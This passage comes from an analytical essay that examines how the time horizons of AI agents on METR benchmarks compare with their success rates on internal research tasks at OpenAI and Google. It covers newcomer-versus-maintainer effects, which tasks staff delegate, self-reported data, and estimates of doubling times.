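A larger problem is that the hours may be for different kinds of workers. METR's hours are how long a skilled newcomer takes. For work inside OpenAI, the time "a human" would take could well mean how long a colleague who knows the code would take. On the four problems from METR's own code, newcomers took about 12 times as long as maintainers.

Naam acknowledges this effect, which he puts at up to tenfold, and correctly points out that his gaps are wider, but a factor of 12 would shrink them to about threefold. It would also turn OpenAI's 16 minutes into 3.2 hours of a newcomer's time, almost exactly METR's measurement for Mythos Preview. The close match is partly luck, because METR's four ratios ranged from about 6 to 19, which would give anything from an hour and a half to five hours. If OpenAI's estimates already assume a newcomer, this correction does not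 apply.

The gap matters to an employer who compares agents with experienced staff, even if familiarity explains most of it. Agents with short horizons can still be useful. In an OpenAI survey described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus the help of a mid-career engineer.

### Which tasks the staff hand over

METR confirmed that a person could complete every task in its original suite, but a researcher's request to an agent may be vague, or impossible with the tools available. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If its log-odds of success fall by about 0.46 with each doubling of task length, as OpenAI's October rates imply, its 80% horizon on the possible requests alone would be almost three times as long as its horizon on all requests. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove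 this effect, and he finds that the remaining uncertainty makes little difference. But if more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

Staff also choose what to delegate, and they presumably keep much of the work they expect an agent to do badly. High-level planning, for example, makes up very little of what OpenAI's agents produce. To the extent that staff do this, the success rates are higher than they would be across all research work, and Naam's comparison understates the gap.

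The choice of tasks also affects the trend. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, if 20% of tasks are monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and the rest are model-serving code, with a 25% success rate, the overall rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to 40% of tasks, the overall rate rises to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

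Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where agent use grew notably between January and August in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. But researchers were also delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate at least where tasks of the same length became harder. The published rates do not distinguish the effects of these changes from those of improvements in the models.

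### How far to trust the companies' figures

Both companies are reporting on their own products, and no outsider timed the tasks or graded the work. OpenAI's exclusion of uncertain outcomes could substantially change the success rate. If a fifth of all tasks had uncertain outcomes, a reported rate of 46% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 37% to 57%. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, so the classifier may also be too lenient.

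Google's records are harder to interpret because they cover only one period, which gives no trend. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi complained that he often could not tell what the scores in Google's safety report meant. He also found that the report switched between older models for its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. His complaints concern safety results rather than the chart of staff tasks, but they are a reason to want outside checks.

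Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's. His comparison therefore leaves out the developer of Mythos Preview, the model with the longest horizon METR has measured.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. We can roughly check this with OpenAI's published success rates. We treat two-to-four-hour tasks as lasting 2.8 hours and four-to-eight-hour tasks as lasting 5.7 hours (the geometric middle of each range), then draw METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month.

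| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On these figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, a rate of one doubling every 19 months. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon grew more slowly than forecast between June and October.

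At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon grows almost fourfold in seven months. OpenAI's own version of the ECI implies a similar rate. According to the iXBT report, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or one doubling every 3.7 months at Naam's five points per doubling. The gap between benchmark and real-work horizons would therefore have widened by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about three at 80%.

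The evidence is much stronger for the 50% horizon than for the 80% horizon, because OpenAI measured success rates close to 50%. That evidence suggests that agents are improving rapidly at real research tasks, though more slowly than on benchmarks. The 80% horizon is extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had been 49% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 31 minutes, and its doubling time would have been between five and six months instead of 19.

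This difference has a large effect on forecasts. OpenAI's agents would need about five doublings to go from 16 minutes to the 8.8 hours that Naam infers from the ECI. That would take a little over two years if the horizon doubled every five months, but about eight years if it doubled every 19 months. Measuring success rates on tasks of under half an hour, and having people check a sample of the classifier's decisions, would make it much clearer which doubling time is closer to the truth.
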